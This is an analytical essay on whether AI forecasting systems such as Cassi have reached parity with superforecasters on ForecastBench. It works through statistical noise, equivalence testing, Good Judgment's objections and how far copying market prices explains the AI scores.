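Every forecast is made before the outcome is known, so developers can't tune their systems to the answers and search tools can't find them. Bridgewater's result against superforecasters lacked this protection because it came from two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved. Developers can still practice on old rounds, and the templates for dataset questions are public. Such practice is a legitimate way to improve a forecaster. But Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complains in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that it lets AI teams "teach to the test" in a way that superforecasters could not in 2024.

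When there are many entries, one can score well by luck, even on questions about future events. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one superforecaster's reply to the Institute's survey about the benchmark: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

A rough calculation supports this concern. In April 2026, an entry with forecasts from a single round had a standard error of about 0.9 index points. If its true skill were two points below the superforecasters' published score, it would have about a 1% chance of ranking above them. If errors were independent, the chance that at least one such entry would rank above them would be about 20% with 20 entries and about two thirds with 100. The real chances are lower because many entries resemble each other. But entries from different rounds answer different questions,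 so their errors are probably less alike than those of variants tested on a single set.

Entries that lead by luck tend to fall back as more questions resolve. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind entries were above the superforecasters on the preliminary ranking, but by April 13 three had dropped below them. Good Judgment described the earlier result as "noise in a small sample", which is plausible for those three. The fourth stayed above, and the Institute later concluded that AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May.

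The superforecasters' own luck is harder to correct. They took part in only one round, so if they did unusually well or badly in it, every AI entry since then has had a harder or easier target. Testing more AI systems does not reduce this error.

### The July 2026 parity claim

On July 16, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had "likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench". The superforecasters still ranked first overall, but the Institute could no longer reject the hypothesis that four AI entries were as accurate as they were. It reported one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's.

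The Institute also reported that Cassi was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. It considers market questions a better test of human-like forecasting, because they often require judgment about unusual events, whereas forecasters can do well on dataset questions by looking up data and calculating base rates. On the preliminary ranking, which has only dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

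Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions is small compared with its uncertainty. In August its index was 76.6, one point above theirs, or 0.0047 on the Brier scale. The intervals in *The copier line* imply a standard error of about 0.012 for that gap, so if the two were equally good, Cassi would lead by at least this much about 35% of the time. The lead is also probably somewhat inflated because Cassi had the highest score among many entries.

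The 17 entries are stronger evidence that AI has an advantage on dataset questions, but they count as far fewer than 17 independent confirmations. At least three came from one company, entries in the same round answered the same questions, and all were compared with the same superforecaster score. A week in which most share prices rose could have helped many entries at once.

### What an equivalence test would require

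As with the Metaculus results, a non-significant gap doesn't prove equality, because noise can hide a real difference. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reprints the leaderboard from April 20, 2026, in which the superforecasters' overall index was 70.9 (95% interval 69.2 to 72.7) and Cassi's was 67.9 (66.9 to 69.0). These intervals imply a standard error of about 1.04 points for the gap.

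If the standard error was similar in July, a system whose true skill was two points below the superforecasters' would have had a 39% chance of being statistically indistinguishable from them. A system with a shorter record would have had a higher chance, because its score would be noisier. Treating a non-significant gap as parity therefore favors entries with little data.

Showing that the two are practically equal requires a margin, as it did for the Metaculus teams. A standard equivalence test uses two one-sided tests, one to reject that the AI is worse by at least the margin and one to reject that it is better by at least the margin. With each test at the 5% level, both reject when the whole 90% interval for the gap lies within the margin.

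The Institute did not report such a test, but its p-values allow an approximation, again assuming a standard error of 1.04 points:

| Entry | p-value | Superforecasters' estimated lead | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi | 0.41 | 0.2 | −1.5 to 1.9 |
| xAI | 0.16 | 1.0 | −0.7 to 2.7 |
| xAI | 0.15 | 1.1 | −0.6 to 2.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 | 1.1 | −0.6 to 2.8 |

Whether a system passes depends on the margin. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds report in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the best AI score rose by 2.4 points in the year to October 2025. With a margin of 2.4 points, Cassi would pass and the other three would fail. But two systems would then count as equal even if one was a year of progress behind the other. With a margin of 1.2 points, none of the four would pass.

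Even Cassi may have passed at the 2.4-point margin partly because of selection. If its entry was the best of ten equally good ones with independent errors, luck would have added about 0.8 points to its score. Without that luck, the top of its interval would rise from 1.9 to about 2.8, outside the margin.

More AI forecasts would not solve the problem, because much of the noise comes from the superforecasters' single round. If an AI system is exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, it has an 80% chance of passing both tests only when the margin is at least 2.93 standard errors of the estimated gap. That is 1.645 for the tests plus 1.28 to allow for random error in the gap. For a margin of one point, the standard error must be 0.34 or less. The superforecasters' score alone has a standard error of about 0.89, so they would need to answer about seven times as many questions, even if the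 AI's score were known exactly.

The July result still shows progress. Cassi's three-point deficit in April was statistically significant, and by July a deficit that large looked unlikely. De Neufville accurately explains that "parity" in the announcement means the AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters. The Institute also cautioned that its results were "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance", but humans could still have a modest lead under either description.

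### Good Judgment's objections

In *Not So Fast*, published in July 2026, Good Judgment objected that the Institute was comparing constantly improving AI systems with a human baseline from July 2024. The Institute had already warned in its announcement that the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. The old baseline can't show how well superforecasters would do now, when they could use AI to help with research, though it doesn't necessarily favor AI.

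Good Judgment also argued that the 2024 round didn't let superforecasters work the way that makes them most accurate. They worked largely alone, under time pressure, and rarely updated their forecasts. About eight people answered each question, while Good Judgment normally assigns at least 16 and has them discuss their reasoning. It cited randomized research showing that teams forecast better than individuals.

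Matching the ForecastBench baseline is therefore easier than matching a well-organized team of superforecasters. The baseline's lack of updating matters less, because AI entries also get only one forecast for each market question. A reader commenting on *How well can large language models predict the future?* made the opposite complaint, that comparing one model with a group's median is unfair to the model because the median is usually more accurate than a typical member. That objection applies less to Cassi, whose system combines several models.

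Good Judgment also questioned the distinction between market and dataset questions. The Institute's examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment pointed out that forecasters can use sports or climate databases to approach both, much as they would for dataset questions. A lead on market questions is therefore weaker evidence of judgment about unusual events than the Institute suggests.

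### Copying the market price

ForecastBench gives tournament entries the market price from ten days before the deadline, and a system can score well by repeating it. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 had the best score on market questions, ahead of several newer models. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been given and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment complained that the July announcement didn't discuss whether the new leaders were doing something similar.

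*The copier line* makes it possible to check how far copying could take them. It calculates the score that a forecaster would get by submitting the price unchanged:

| Forecaster | Brier index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown to entrants | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
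| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Seeing the market price helps ordinary models a lot, but they would do even better if they copied it exactly. Three quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than a copier would. Cassi scored well above what it could have by copying even the latest price, so simple copying can't explain its score. A system might still gain by finding a more accurate price elsewhere, such as by using Polymarket's price to answer a question from the play-money site Manifold. Superforecasters also saw market prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations.

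It is less certain that Cassi has beaten the market. *The copier line* gives a p-value of 0.004 for Cassi's lead over the price and 0.017 for the superforecasters' lead. It argues that neither needs a correction for the 527 entries tested, because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who made only one entry. But the Institute singled out Cassi because it already had a leading score, probably on many of the same questions. A p-value of 0.004 stays below 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction for at most 12 tries, and ForecastBench has had far more entries than that.

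Most AI models seem to add very little information to the market price. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Vaticinus Research (2026), which develops forecasting systems, measured how much each forecast improved a statistical model that already used the price. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds, AI forecasts improved the log score by about 0.001 per question, or 0.1 points on Metaculus's scale. The gain did not grow as newer models appeared. Superforecasters improved the score by about 0.09, or nine points, but that figure comes from 23 people in one round. The AI result mainly describes standard models with simple prompts. Outside teams' systems, which used their own research tools, did slightly better, although Vaticinus Research considers that difference fragile.

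Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test of an AI system on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better than both in September 2025, when they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% and the market-implied probability was slightly over 90%. This is a small advantage on one decision. If the market's probability was 92%, its Brier score was 0.0064, compared with a perfect 0 for the superforecasters. The Federal Reserve makes only about eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test provides little evidence about who forecasts better in general.

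### A new superforecaster round

The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions that ask for a range of values. It had apparently not published the results by early December. The August standings, with Cassi one point ahead on market questions, therefore still relied on the human forecasts from 2024.

If the AI systems and superforecasters answer the same new questions, the Institute can compare them question by question, without estimating difficulty across two years. If it also named the AI entries it would test before the outcomes were known, for example the four from its July announcement, the comparison would avoid the winner's curse. Good Judgment warns that another one-time round would "merely reset the clock". It would prefer a continuing competition in which people and AI systems can update their forecasts on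 questions that public and private decision makers choose.
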